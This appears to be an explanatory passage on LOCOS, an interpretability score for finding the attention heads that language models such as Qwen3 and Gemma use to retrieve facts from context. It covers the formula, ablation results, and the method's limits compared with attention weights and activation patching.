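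To get one number per head, LOCOS adds up the contributions from the $m$ tokens of the hidden fact and subtracts what a stretch of the same length contributes elsewhere in the $n$-token text:

$$s_{\text{LOCOS}} = \text{average over answer tokens of}\left[\ \sum_{j \in \text{fact}} \phi_{tj} \;-\; \frac{m}{n-m} \sum_{j \notin \text{fact}} \phi_{tj}\ \right]$$

In a made-up example from the paper, a 12-token fact contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3. An average stretch of 12 other tokens therefore contributes 0.23, and the score is about 4.5. Without the rescaling, the rest of the text would outweigh the fact simply because it is longer.

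Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS on six models from three families, including Qwen3, with questions whose answers the model can't simply copy. They disabled the heads with the highest LOCOS scores by replacing each head's query with an average query, so that the current token no longer affected where the head attended. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, disabling the top 50 of 1,152 heads reduced overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the 50 heads with the highest retrieval scores reduced it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. Disabling the top LOCOS heads hardly changed the model's performance on simple arithmetic or on facts it already knew, so these heads are not equally important for every task.

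They also ran LOCOS with attention weights in place of $\phi$. This version still compares the fact with the rest of the text but ignores what the head adds to the answer. It found many of the important heads in the same model, where disabling the heads it ranked highest left an overlap of 0.148. It was about as good as LOCOS in two other models and better in the largest Gemma model, where disabling its top 20 heads left 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Attention to the relevant fact is often nearly enough to identify an important head, although LOCOS is more consistent across models.

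LOCOS is also inconclusive about single heads because it measures only a head's direct contribution to the answer, not what later layers do with the head's output. Gema and colleagues compared its ten highest-scoring heads with the ten that mattered most in activation patching and found only two in common in one model and three in another. They recommend treating the top heads as collectively important.

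No published trial appears to use LOCOS to decide which heads get a shorter attention window. Gema and colleagues suggest using it to save memory, but they warn that relying on it alone could cut off heads in the middle layers that other methods identify as important.
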